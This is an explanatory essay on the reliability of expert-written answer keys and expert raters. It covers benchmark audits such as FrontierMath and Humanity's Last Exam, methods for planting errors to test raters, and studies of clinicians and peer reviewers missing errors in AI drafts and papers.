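Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which isn't scored, so more than 27% of the exam's answers were right. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many revisions changed a question or answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by about 10 points on the whole exam and by about 38 points on the items with such changes. The other items can't have contributed much to the rise, so the changed ones must make up roughly a quarter of the exam (10/38 is about 26%). This estimate is close to FutureHouse's figure, although it covers every subject and includes some repairs to notation.

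FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows that a second human review can badly underestimate the errors. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson, 2024) said that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (Epoch AI, October 2025) gave the original estimate of the error rate as 7% and used 10% as a conservative figure. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems at the time.

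Epoch AI then used AI models to look for mistakes. According to a May 2026 notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, this review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI believed most of these errors were real. Human reviewers went through them, and on 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the original problems. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which implies an original total of 350. If the 2024 subsample was typical of the later set, the second reviewers caught about one error in eight.

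Most of the problems were worth keeping. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that models scored higher on the new version but ranked in a similar order. Such corrections might change a comparison between experts and non-experts more, because experts are more likely to share the mistakes of the people who wrote the key.

The highest rates of faulty questions or answers have been in physics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a Yale-led audit of the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of 202 text-only questions. Physics doctoral students then reviewed the 98 questions that the model never got right according to the key. They found that the question or its recorded answer was faulty in 86 cases, the automatic grader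 had rejected a correct answer in 4, and the model had made a mistake in 8.

One of the faulty items concerns the angles between stars as two observers see them. It asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, and the key gives −√2. The ratio can't be negative, because a cosine never exceeds 1 and so neither quantity can be negative. The author derived the right algebraic expression but made a mistake in the final arithmetic, and the correct answer is 2 − √2. Expert reviewers missed the error, although checking the sign would have revealed it.

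CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions about the theory of solids and similar matter. Specialists reviewed every question, whether or not a model had missed it. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and discarded one. In a third set, CritPt, they reviewed 56 of the 70 problems and found faults in 21. Many of the faults were missing assumptions. In one CritPt problem, the author had not said which of two common conventions to use, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of four.

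Ansari and colleagues point out that in many cases the model had solved a problem correctly and the recorded solution was wrong. CMT-Benchmark has only 50 questions, so each wrong answer in the key can lower a model's score by 2 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Sol's score there rose from 61% to 87% after the repairs.

Grading errors can distort a test's results even when the question and key are sound. On PHYBench, a set of physics problems that extends to Olympiad level, Ansari and colleagues attributed 40 of 56 rejections to errors by the automatic grader. For example, the grader rejected a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key gave the equivalent √6P/18. A researcher who uses such a grader to decide which answer in a pair is correct could mark raters down for choosing a correct one.

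### Why the error rates differ so much

The audits measured different things, as the table shows.

| Audit | Items reviewed | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, Humanity's Last Exam | Text-only chemistry and biology | Answer conflicts with the literature | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues, same exam | Two rounds of 200 | Expert disagreement | 15.4% |
| Zhai and colleagues, same exam | All 2,500 | Repairable fault in question, answer or solution | 46%, with another 28% uncertain |
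| Besiroglu and colleagues, FrontierMath | Random subsample | Error that needed correcting | About 5% |
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath | Whole set | Error corrected or problem removed | 42% |
| Ansari and colleagues, physics in Humanity's Last Exam | 98 that a model missed | Wrong answer or badly specified question | 88% |
| Ansari and colleagues, CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | Wrong answer or badly specified question | 60% |

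Zhai and colleagues used the broadest definition of a fault. Their 19 categories include redundant steps in a worked solution and garbled notation, which accounted for 95% of the faults they recorded in the wording of computer science questions. But in biology and medicine, 97% of the faults they recorded in answers were plain wrong answers. The uncertain category also depends on who does the auditing. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in subjects where they thought they could settle what was correct, and put doubtful questions from other subjects in the uncertain category.

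The time reviewers spend also matters. The original reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. In five minutes a reviewer can see that a question is clear and that its solution looks competent, but would usually miss a wrong sign in the middle of a long derivation. FrontierMath problems take specialists hours or days to solve, and a reviewer who reads someone else's solution is likely to follow its reasoning, including any mistakes. This may be why the 2024 reviews found so few errors, although Besiroglu and colleagues don't say how long the reviewers spent.

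The rules for contributors probably raised the error rate further. Humanity's Last Exam offered prizes and accepted only questions that leading models had failed. A question with a wrong recorded answer passes this filter easily, because a model that solves it correctly appears to have failed. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter discards 760 sound questions and keeps 190. If the models never repeat a contributor's mistake, it also keeps all 50 bad questions, so the share of wrong answers rises from 5% to 21%. This can happen without anyone being careless or dishonest. The problem gets worse as models improve, and if they could answer 95% of the sound questions, the share would rise to just over half.

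An audit that starts from a model's apparent failures concentrates the errors in the same way. The 88% figure for physics applies only to the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol missed. The 86 faulty questions make up 43% of all 202, which is a minimum if the reviewers' judgments are right, because nobody reviewed the 104 questions on which the model agreed with the key. Some of those could also be wrong, if the model and the question's author made the same mistake.

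Those judgments may also be wrong. Two people independently classified 196 items across the four physics sets that doctoral students reviewed, and they disagreed on 56 (28.6%). A third reviewer settled each dispute. The students could also see a preliminary review written by an AI model, which may have biased them towards its conclusion. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, 24 items were in dispute. Even if the third reviewer had been wrong every time, at least 62 of the 98 items would still count as faulty, so the broad finding doesn't depend on those decisions, though it does assume that the reviewers weren't misled together.

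None of these rates applies to an ordinary test of preference labels. A question about how often to take methotrexate is far easier to check than a research calculation, so its key should be much more reliable. But easy questions may not separate experts from non-experts. The questions that do, such as those in GPQA, tend to have the keys that are hardest to verify. Experts dispute some of GPQA's recorded answers. A researcher who makes a test harder in order to reveal an expertise advantage should expect to spend more time checking the key.

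### Evidence that does not rest on expert opinion

The most secure answers come from formal proof. Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer then checks every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test of this kind, with 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one. No expert could have written a faulty key because nobody knew the answers. But a person still has to translate each problem into Lean, and if the translation leaves out a condition, a valid proof may settle a different question from the one the mathematician meant. Very few of the questions that doctors or lawyers judge have a formal version.

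Researchers can often check code by running it. If two model answers each include a function that sorts dates, a researcher can run both on the same dates and see which sorts them correctly. But tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. Ansari and colleagues note that auditors have found more defects in software benchmarks that experts had already cleaned up.

Running a program can also answer a slightly different question from the one on the exam. Zhai and colleagues revised a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what share of the draft the second model should be expected to accept if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly less than all of it, because the hardware uses different routines for drafting and checking and gets slightly different numbers. Zhai and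 colleagues changed the answer to exactly all of it, which is what the theory implies. Someone who ran the program might well have observed the original answer. The revision is reasonable if the question is about the algorithm, but running the code could not have settled whether it was.

In medicine, a biopsy may show whether a shadow on an X-ray was cancer, and a year or two of follow-up may show it for patients who had no biopsy. But doctors mostly biopsy patients whose scans look suspicious, so an answer key that relies on biopsies leaves out many of the cancers that nobody suspected. The experts got those cases wrong, so leaving them out makes the experts look more accurate. Biopsy results also depend on expert judgment, because a pathologist has to interpret the tissue, but the pathologist is at least a different expert looking at different evidence.

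Primary documents are the easiest way to check the answers to many questions of fact. The regulator's notice settles the methotrexate schedule, and the statute settles how many days a tenant has to appeal. FutureHouse did this kind of check when it compared exam answers with the literature. However, papers can be wrong or contradict one another, and a statute may have changed since the question was written. Experts also write the guidelines, so an anaphylaxis guideline can contain a mistake that the doctors who follow it share. But a guideline normally gives reasons and cites studies that a researcher can examine, unlike an unexplained entry in an answer key.

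### Solving the question again

If there is no outside evidence, a researcher can ask another expert to solve the question without seeing the recorded answer. Ansari and colleagues did this for CritPt because its official solutions were not public. The specialists derived their own answers and then compared the model's responses with them. For CMT-Benchmark, the reviewers had the official solutions but were asked to outline an approach before reading one.

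Having a second expert derive the answer independently is a much stronger check than having them sign off on the first expert's answer. If two experts each get 90% of two-way questions right and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of the questions, and only about 1.2% of those shared answers will be wrong. The error rate should be lower on open-ended questions, since two people who go wrong independently will rarely arrive at the same wrong answer. The calculation fails if both experts learned the same mistaken rule, as two of the doctors who reach for an antihistamine first could work separately and still agree.

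It helps if the second expert comes from a different specialty or uses different methods. An allergist could check an emergency doctor's answer about anaphylaxis, and a physicist who uses numerical simulation could check an algebraic result. Deriving an answer may take a day, compared with five minutes to approve one. In CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, only one specialist reviewed each problem.

### Letting models flag doubtful items

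Researchers can save expert time by sending reviewers only the items on which AI models disagree with the key. Epoch AI's experience suggests that this can work very well, since the models' flags led to far more corrections than earlier human reviews had. The fact-checking benchmark DeepFact also lets models challenge its labels.

An audit can shift the key towards the models' answers. Reviewers never see the items where a model and the key give the same wrong answer, and they may accept a wrong answer because of a model's fluent argument for it. A worked example shows that an audit can greatly improve a key and still bias it.

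Suppose an answer key is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions that each have two possible answers. A model answers 90% of the questions correctly, and its errors are unrelated to the key's. The two disagree on 180 questions. The key is wrong on 90 of these, and the model is wrong on the other 90. If reviewers check the disagreements and decide 90% of each kind correctly, they fix 81 of the key's errors, miss 9, and introduce 9 new ones by siding with the model. Another 10 errors remain because the model gives the same wrong answers as the key. The key now has 28 errors instead of 100, but 19 of them match the model's mistakes.

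Before the audit, the model would have scored 82%, and so would a human expert who was equally accurate and made unrelated errors. Against the revised key, the model scores 91.0% and the human 87.8%. Both are actually right 90% of the time, so the audit has given the model a lead of about 3 points. A researcher who used the key to compare human experts with model judges could easily mistake that lead for a difference in ability. The same bias would favour non-experts who had consulted a similar model over experts who hadn't.

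The researcher can avoid some of this. To estimate how many shared errors remain, the researcher can send reviewers a random sample of the items on which the model and the key agree. Reviewers can solve each item before seeing either answer, and the researcher can then show them both answers in random order without revealing which is the model's. Models from the family under test should have no part in flagging items. Zhai and colleagues, several of whom work on the Qwen team, evaluated Qwen models on the exam they had revised. Experts made the final decisions, but the evidence they weighed included the models' attempts.

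Some items will remain doubtful after these checks. Zhai and colleagues keep theirs in a separate set, with a note of the expertise needed to resolve each one. A researcher testing preference labels can leave such items out of the main result, then recalculate the expertise advantage with the doubtful labels set first one way and then the other. If 5% of the items are doubtful, this can move the advantage by at most 5 points in either direction. It moves the full 5 points only if experts and non-experts gave opposite answers on every doubtful item.

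## Planting errors for expert raters to find

A researcher who changes "once a week" to "every day" in an answer about methotrexate knows where the mistake is and what the text should say, as long as the original answer was right. The correct label therefore comes from the edit and doesn't depend on raters' opinions.

Planting an error takes much less expertise than finding every error in an answer. To find them all, a checker has to verify each statement, and a checker who finds nothing wrong may not know enough to notice the errors. To plant one, a researcher confirms a single statement from a document, such as the regulator's notice on methotrexate, and then changes it so that it is false. A careful non-specialist can do this, but specialists are still useful for judging whether the error would matter to a patient and whether it resembles the errors that models make.

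### From real failures to a scored test

1. Collect errors that models have made on this kind of question. Users' complaints and raters' written justifications are good places to look.
2. Sort the errors into types, such as wrong doses, invented sources and missing warnings, and note how common each type is. *CatchBench* (2026), a test of when people or programs can catch failures by AI agents, requires every planted fault to correspond to a documented kind of failure.
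3. Insert one error into sound material. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted errors in papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted, because their scoring could penalise a reviewer for reporting a real mistake that was already there.
4. Confirm that the new text is wrong. Someone who didn't make the edit should check it against a document and look for any reasonable reading that makes it true.
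5. Mix in untouched controls on similar subjects. Without them, a rater who calls everything wrong gets a perfect score.
6. Hide the items in ordinary work, in the same layout and at roughly the rate at which real errors occur.
7. Score hits and false alarms separately, and count a hit only if the rater identifies the planted error.

The fourth step is necessary even though the researcher made the edit on purpose, because an edit can leave a statement true. Raters who rightly accept that statement then appear to have missed an error. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI models as reviewers of chip designs, reports a similar problem with its labels. Most models appeared to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one source until the researchers audited the simulations used to decide what counted as a bug.

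Varying the severity of the errors makes the results more informative. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used three levels in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. Among their citation errors, subtle ones slightly misquote a value, clear ones attribute the wrong method to a source, and blatant ones reverse the source's conclusion. They spread 12 errors over three copies of each paper, so that no copy had an implausible number of mistakes, and kept a fourth copy clean to measure false alarms.

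### One answer pair and ten raters

In the earlier methotrexate pair, the researcher first corrects answer B so that both answers tell the patient to take the dose once a week. Answer A is still short and curt, and B is still long and friendly. To plant the error, the researcher changes B's schedule back to "every day with breakfast" and changes nothing else. The control is an untouched pair about alendronic acid, an osteoporosis drug that many people also take once a week. A rater who merely distrusts weekly schedules will wrongly report an error in it.

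Ten pharmacists see both pairs among their ordinary work. They record which answer is better, then mark any serious factual error. These results are invented:

| Rater | Preference in planted pair | Error marked in planted pair | Error marked in control pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | A | "Every day" | None |
| 6 | A | "Every day" | "Once a week" |
| 7 | B | "Every day" | None |
| 8 | A | None | None |
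| 9 | B | None | None |
| 10 | B | A genuine side effect | "Once a week" |

Seven of the ten raters found the planted error, and two marked a sound statement in the control. The hit rate is 70%, the false-alarm rate is 20% and d′ is about 1.37. Rater 10 marked something in answer B other than the planted error. A researcher who asked only whether B contained a mistake would have counted eight hits.

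Seven raters also chose A, but they aren't the same seven who saw the error. Rater 7 saw it and preferred B anyway, while Rater 8 chose A without noticing it. The researcher can show the pair without the planted error to ten other pharmacists to find out how many people choose A for its style. If three of them prefer A, the planted error has raised A's share from 30% to 70%.

Accuracy also depends on which answer carries the error. Suppose that a share h of raters notice the error and act on it, and that the rest choose as they would have between the sound answers, with a share b of them choosing B. Expected accuracy is then

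- h + (1 − h)(1 − b) when the error is in B
- h + (1 − h)b when the error is in A

When h is 60% and b is 70%, accuracy is 72% in the first case and 88% in the second, although the raters are equally good at spotting the error in both. Planting the error in A for half the raters and in B for the other half removes the effect of b, because average accuracy is then h + (1 − h)/2, which is 80% here.

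With only ten raters and one pair, seven hits are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

### DeepFact's hidden claims

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) planted errors to test specialists on a much harder task, checking claims in long research reports written by AI tools. They recruited PhD students who had published and reviewed papers in the relevant subject. They preferred students to faculty because, in a pilot, more senior researchers had often been less attuned to fine detail. Each expert wrote six research questions, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking.

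The test set had 621 claims from 15 reports in five fields. Of these, 143 were hidden items with known answers, and 120 of those contained planted errors. Huang and colleagues based the errors on a list of ways AI research goes wrong when collecting evidence, analysing it or generalising from it. For a collection error, they swapped the names of two studies of antibiotic resistance in soil, so that each finding was attributed to the wrong study. For an analysis error, they changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. For a generalisation error, they took a report's statement that perseverance was among the factors associated with the listening scores of 245 Duolingo users and changed it to say that perseverance was the primary factor.

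Without AI help, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, despite reporting high confidence. In three further rounds, they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of increasingly capable AI fact-checkers, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. They judged the same claims each time, so part of the gain may have come from the extra attention.

### What the 60.8% shows

A coin toss is a poor baseline for this result, which was only slightly better than that, because most of the hidden claims were planted errors. The experts could label a claim supported, contradictory or inconclusive. When Huang and colleagues scored automated fact-checkers, they merged the last two labels into "unsupported". If they scored the experts in the same way, someone who labelled every claim unsupported without reading it would have been right on all 120 planted errors, and so on at least 84% of the hidden claims.

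The experts did worse than that because they accepted many of the planted errors. A score of 60.8% means they judged 87 claims correctly and 56 incorrectly. Only 23 of the hidden claims had no planted error, so if the experts misjudged all 23, they missed 33 of the 120 errors. If they judged all 23 correctly, they missed 56. Their miss rate was therefore between 28% and 47%. The accuracy figure mostly measures missed errors and shows very little about false alarms.

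These limits depend on the two-label scoring. If a planted error counted as found only when the expert labeled it contradictory, an expert who labeled it inconclusive would have been scored as missing it, despite not accepting the claim. In that case, the true miss rate could be lower.

Experts' measured accuracy can depend heavily on how uncertain answers are counted. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on mock cases that a forensic laboratory in Houston gave its own examiners. In 558 determinations with known answers, mostly about whether the same gun had fired two items, the examiners gave no wrong answers but called 225 inconclusive. Their accuracy is 100% if inconclusive answers are excluded and about 60% if they count as failures. The laboratory accepts inconclusive answers as satisfactory because some of the evidence was too poor to support a conclusion.

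A faulty answer key probably doesn't explain DeepFact's low score. About a month after the last round, Huang and colleagues showed the experts the hidden claims and explained how they had made them, and the experts agreed with 99.3% of the recorded answers. The experts didn't derive these answers independently, but if many of the planted errors had been defensible statements, specialists in the subject would probably have said so.

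The study had no non-expert group, so it measured how accurate experts were but not whether they were more accurate than non-experts. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* says the problem was "not a lack of expertise" but the difficulty of the task. The difficulty is plausible, since a single claim could take hours to check. But if skilled non-experts had scored 40% on the same claims, the experts would have led by about 21 points, and if the non-experts had scored 65%, they would have beaten the experts. The pilot gives some slight evidence that narrow expertise matters. When Huang and colleagues asked a specialist in one branch of language-model research to check a report on another branch, the work was often slower and contained more errors, though they give no figures.

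### Errors that are too easy or too hard

If everyone finds the planted errors, the test can't show an expertise advantage. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a commercial test on which firearms examiners' error rates are usually 1% or less. The president of the company that sells it has acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier. In 2023 the company sent out a harder set, in which none of the four bullets came from the gun in question. One came from a visibly different type of gun, and 98% of examiners ruled it out. On the other three, 19% of the answers wrongly declared a match.

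Errors that nobody finds are just as uninformative. The researcher can tell whether such an error is just hard to notice by showing it to the raters afterwards, as Huang and colleagues did. If specialists still see nothing wrong, the researcher should probably drop the item. Plotting the hit rate at each level of severity is also useful. Zubeldia and colleagues, who tested AI reviewers, found that the hit rate mostly rose from subtle errors to blatant ones. If it doesn't rise, the severity labels or the scoring may be wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues also warn against comparing severity across types of error, since a "subtle" citation error may be harder to find than a "subtle" arithmetic one.

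Planted errors also tend to be easier to find than natural ones. On the same chip designs, the AI reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones, probably because the planted bugs changed a single visible symbol, while the real ones were in code that a model had written to look right. Human raters may also find one odd word easier to spot than a mistake that fits the argument around it, though the difference may not be threefold.

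A researcher can make the errors more natural by getting a model to produce them, since they will then be in the model's own style. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of tests for false statements by AI models, calls these errors semi-natural and gives the example of withholding a document that the model needs to answer correctly. However, someone must check the whole answer for other errors, and such a test contains too many mistakes caused by missing documents.

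### Giveaways

Raters can find planted errors without understanding them if the editing leaves traces. *BuggyMLE* (2026) grades planted programming bugs for realism from 1 to 5. Bugs that score 1 are obvious sabotage, with an invented comment to justify the change. Bugs that score 4 or 5 look like honest mistakes.

DeepFact may have had a giveaway of this kind. In two of the three examples that Huang and colleagues print, the altered sentence lacks the web link that ended the original. If the experts saw the sentences in that form, the missing link gave them a reason for doubt that required no knowledge of the subject. They still missed many of the errors, and would probably have scored even lower without this clue.

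One way to test whether planted errors are recognisable is to ask experts to sort them from natural ones. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) describes a blinded check that mixed 12 planted faults with 12 from real software projects. A check this small can reveal only obvious clues. Someone guessing would get 17 or more of the 24 right about 3% of the time, so 17 is a reasonable threshold for suspicion. But a judge who identifies the source correctly 60% of the time would reach that score only about once in five attempts.

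A researcher can also test whether a simple program can pick out the altered answers using only surface features, such as length or a missing link. *CatchBench* requires that such a program fail to identify them. It also helps to edit the controls, replacing one correct sentence with another, so that signs of editing no longer point to an error.

### How often errors appear

People miss more errors when errors are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did.

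Experts may have the same difficulty in their own work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary caseload of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months so that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session and missed 12%. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, but that difference could be due to chance. All six found seven of the 15 cancers the group had missed in ordinary work.

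The error rate can also change how much expertise appears to help. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *Hip fracture or not?*, used two sets of X-rays, one with fractures in 80% of the images and the other with fractures in 20%. They showed X-rays to doctors who regularly deal with hip fractures and to doctors and medical students who don't.

| Fractures in the set | Group | Missed fractures | False alarms | d′ |
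|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Experts | 19.7% | 24.7% | 1.68 |
| | Others | 27.9% | 27.7% | 1.29 |
| 20% | Experts | 23.6% | 22.2% | 1.63 |
| | Others | 24.6% | 29.9% | 1.32 |

The experts' lead in finding fractures fell from 8 points to 1, mostly because the two groups changed how readily they reported a fracture, although this shift was only just statistically significant. The experts' lead in d′ fell much less, from 0.39 to 0.31. A researcher who recorded only misses would have concluded that expertise hardly matters when fractures are uncommon. Zhang and colleagues dropped 25 sets of answers with accuracy below 60%. Of these, 22 came from non-experts, so the exclusions probably made the experts' lead look smaller than it was.

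In DeepFact, 27% of the claims without planted errors were unsupported, and the planted errors raised the share for the whole test set to about 41%. Huang and colleagues chose important and risky claims, so errors were probably less common in the reports as a whole. Experts reading those reports in the ordinary way might miss even more.

A realistic error rate makes a separate test expensive. If 5% of answers contain an error, a test with 100 planted errors needs 2,000 answers. Hiding the errors in ordinary work avoids most of this cost, because the developer needs labels for the other 1,900 anyway.

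### Raters who know they are being tested

The six radiologists who read all 100 cases together knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. But their design can't separate the effect of knowing about the test from the effect of seeing more cancers.

People may treat a test differently from ordinary work if they know it is a test. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* explains that laboratories may analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although they analyse ordinary samples once. It also mentions anecdotal reports of laboratories that stop other work to concentrate on the test. A rater who knows that a pair is a test might similarly look up every claim in it but skim ordinary pairs.

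To prevent this, staff outside the firearms section at Houston's forensic laboratory prepare the mock cases and package them like police submissions, according to Neuman and colleagues. They mark bullets with ultraviolet ink that examiners can't see, so that managers can later tell which gun fired each one. The mock cases amount to about 5% of the section's usual output.

Developers can run such tests without deceiving raters about them. Evans and colleagues obtained written consent beforehand, and a developer can tell raters that some pairs are tests without saying which, though even this may make raters more careful. To keep their experts attentive, Huang and colleagues paid only those who passed a check on the hidden claims, so the 60.8% probably doesn't reflect a lack of effort.

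A researcher can check whether raters have identified the hidden items by comparing the time raters spend on those items with the time they spend on similar ordinary pairs. The researcher can also measure how knowing about a test affects raters by giving two groups the same items, with the same error rate, and presenting them as a test to one group and as ordinary work to the other.

### Missing information

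Most planted errors are false statements because these are easy to make and score. But a model's answer can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. For example, patients on methotrexate need to report a sore throat, unexplained bruising or mouth ulcers promptly, since these can be signs of a serious blood problem. If a researcher deletes that warning from an otherwise correct answer, every remaining sentence is still true. A rater can look up a suspicious statement, but will notice a missing one only if they know it should be there. Expertise may well matter more for catching omissions, so a test that contains only false statements could understate how much it matters.

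DeepFact's format could not test this fully. Its list of errors includes leaving out contrary evidence, but the experts judged one sentence at a time, so they could not judge a sentence that had been left out.

Omissions are also harder to score, because every answer leaves something out and a rater who complains about a different missing warning may be right. Before the test begins, the researcher should use a guideline to list the essential information, then count a hit only if the rater names the deleted item. Controls should contain everything on the list. If raters catch far fewer omissions than false statements of similar severity, the researcher should score the two separately, because a single average would depend on how many of each were planted.

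Showing answers in pairs makes omissions easier to catch. If answer B contains the warning about bruising, a rater can notice that A lacks it, even if they didn't already know it was necessary. But two answers from the same model may well omit the same warning, and a rater who notices this can't record it in a preference label.

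## What planted errors have shown in medicine, law and science

DeepFact's specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, but claims in long research reports are unusually hard to check. Checking a short message to a patient is easier, yet doctors in one experiment missed an even larger share of the errors.

### Doctors who check AI drafts

More than 100 health systems use AI to help doctors answer patients' online messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A language model drafts a reply, which the doctor edits if necessary and sends. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation of this process in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors.

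One faulty draft had a typo in a drug's name, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth replied to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal complication of diabetes, as if the child had a stomach bug.

Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. On average, physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four others must therefore have edited each draft but left the error in, so some physicians who missed an error had not skipped over the message.

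The drafts about the clot and the child were dangerous mainly because they didn't tell the patient to get urgent care. The miss rates for all four errors were nearly the same. With 20 physicians and four errors, this is only weak evidence that such omissions are no harder to catch than false statements.

### How checking a draft differs from rating a pair

A doctor checking a draft sends it unless something looks wrong, so an inattentive doctor approves any error in it. A rater comparing two answers has to pick one, so if a third of raters notice an error and the rest choose at random, about 67% of the labels will still be correct. Seeing both answers can also help the rater notice the error, as when "this is probably a stomach bug" appears beside "take your child to hospital now".

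Doctors check drafts to get through their inbox, while a rater's only job is to evaluate the answers. A doctor may also notice a typo in a drug's name and leave it because the patient will understand, but this kind of test counts that as a miss. The two-thirds miss rate is therefore probably too high for paid raters who see a sound answer beside a flawed one, though it may be more accurate for raters who score one answer at a time.

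### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half were offered ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

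Three physicians who didn't know which advice each participant had received scored the participants' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the harm because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the second group's leading diagnosis was correct in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice (the average of 90.5% and 62% is about 76%).

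Every participant was offered AI advice, so the trial can't separate the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study that offers some evidence on this. Wrong AI recommendations pushed the accuracy of its 223 healthcare professionals significantly below baseline, so at least some of them could apparently have reached the right answer without the wrong advice.

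Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to put 50 mammograms into standard categories. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each image and believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
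|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists led the least experienced by less than 3 points when the suggestion was right and by about 26 points when it was wrong. A researcher who had used only correct suggestions would have concluded that experience hardly mattered. A test of preference labels could likewise miss the effect of experience if most of the answers are sound.

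Misses like these can happen without fluent AI-written text, which people often blame for them. The radiologists saw only a category, and many still went along with it. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent text makes the problem worse, but says the studies it identified had not tested this directly.

Developers should be careful about showing raters an AI verdict before they label. DeepFact's experts became much more accurate when they could see an AI fact-checker's verdicts, but raters who see an AI's verdicts can also adopt its mistakes.

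### Peer reviewers at the BMJ

Experts missed planted errors long before AI drafts existed. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent all three to every reviewer over the course of the study. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% overall. Similarly, in an earlier BMJ experiment, 221 reviewers commented on an average of only two weaknesses in a paper.

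Reviewers differed widely in how many errors they reported. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later discussion of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the lowest of the three averages. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of reporting each error, the standard deviation would be about 1.4. Some reviewers were evidently much better than others, or at least wrote much fuller reports. A developer could use such differences to select raters if the differences persist from one set of items to the next.

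Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments that can make the groups unequal from the start. They were particularly poor at catching errors about the study's context. Reviewers routinely check randomisation in clinical trials, but they probably need to know the surrounding research to spot a problem of context. Raters may likewise catch the kinds of error in model answers that they have learned to look for and miss the rest.

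More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had identified the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Some reviewers therefore found a major flaw but did not recommend rejection, much as a rater can see an error in an answer and still prefer that answer.

Schroter, Black and colleagues first reported the trial in 2004. They randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. On the next paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, and the untrained group found 2.13. The benefit was no longer apparent six months later. A Cochrane review of ten studies likewise concludes that training may slightly improve peer reviewers' ability to detect errors.

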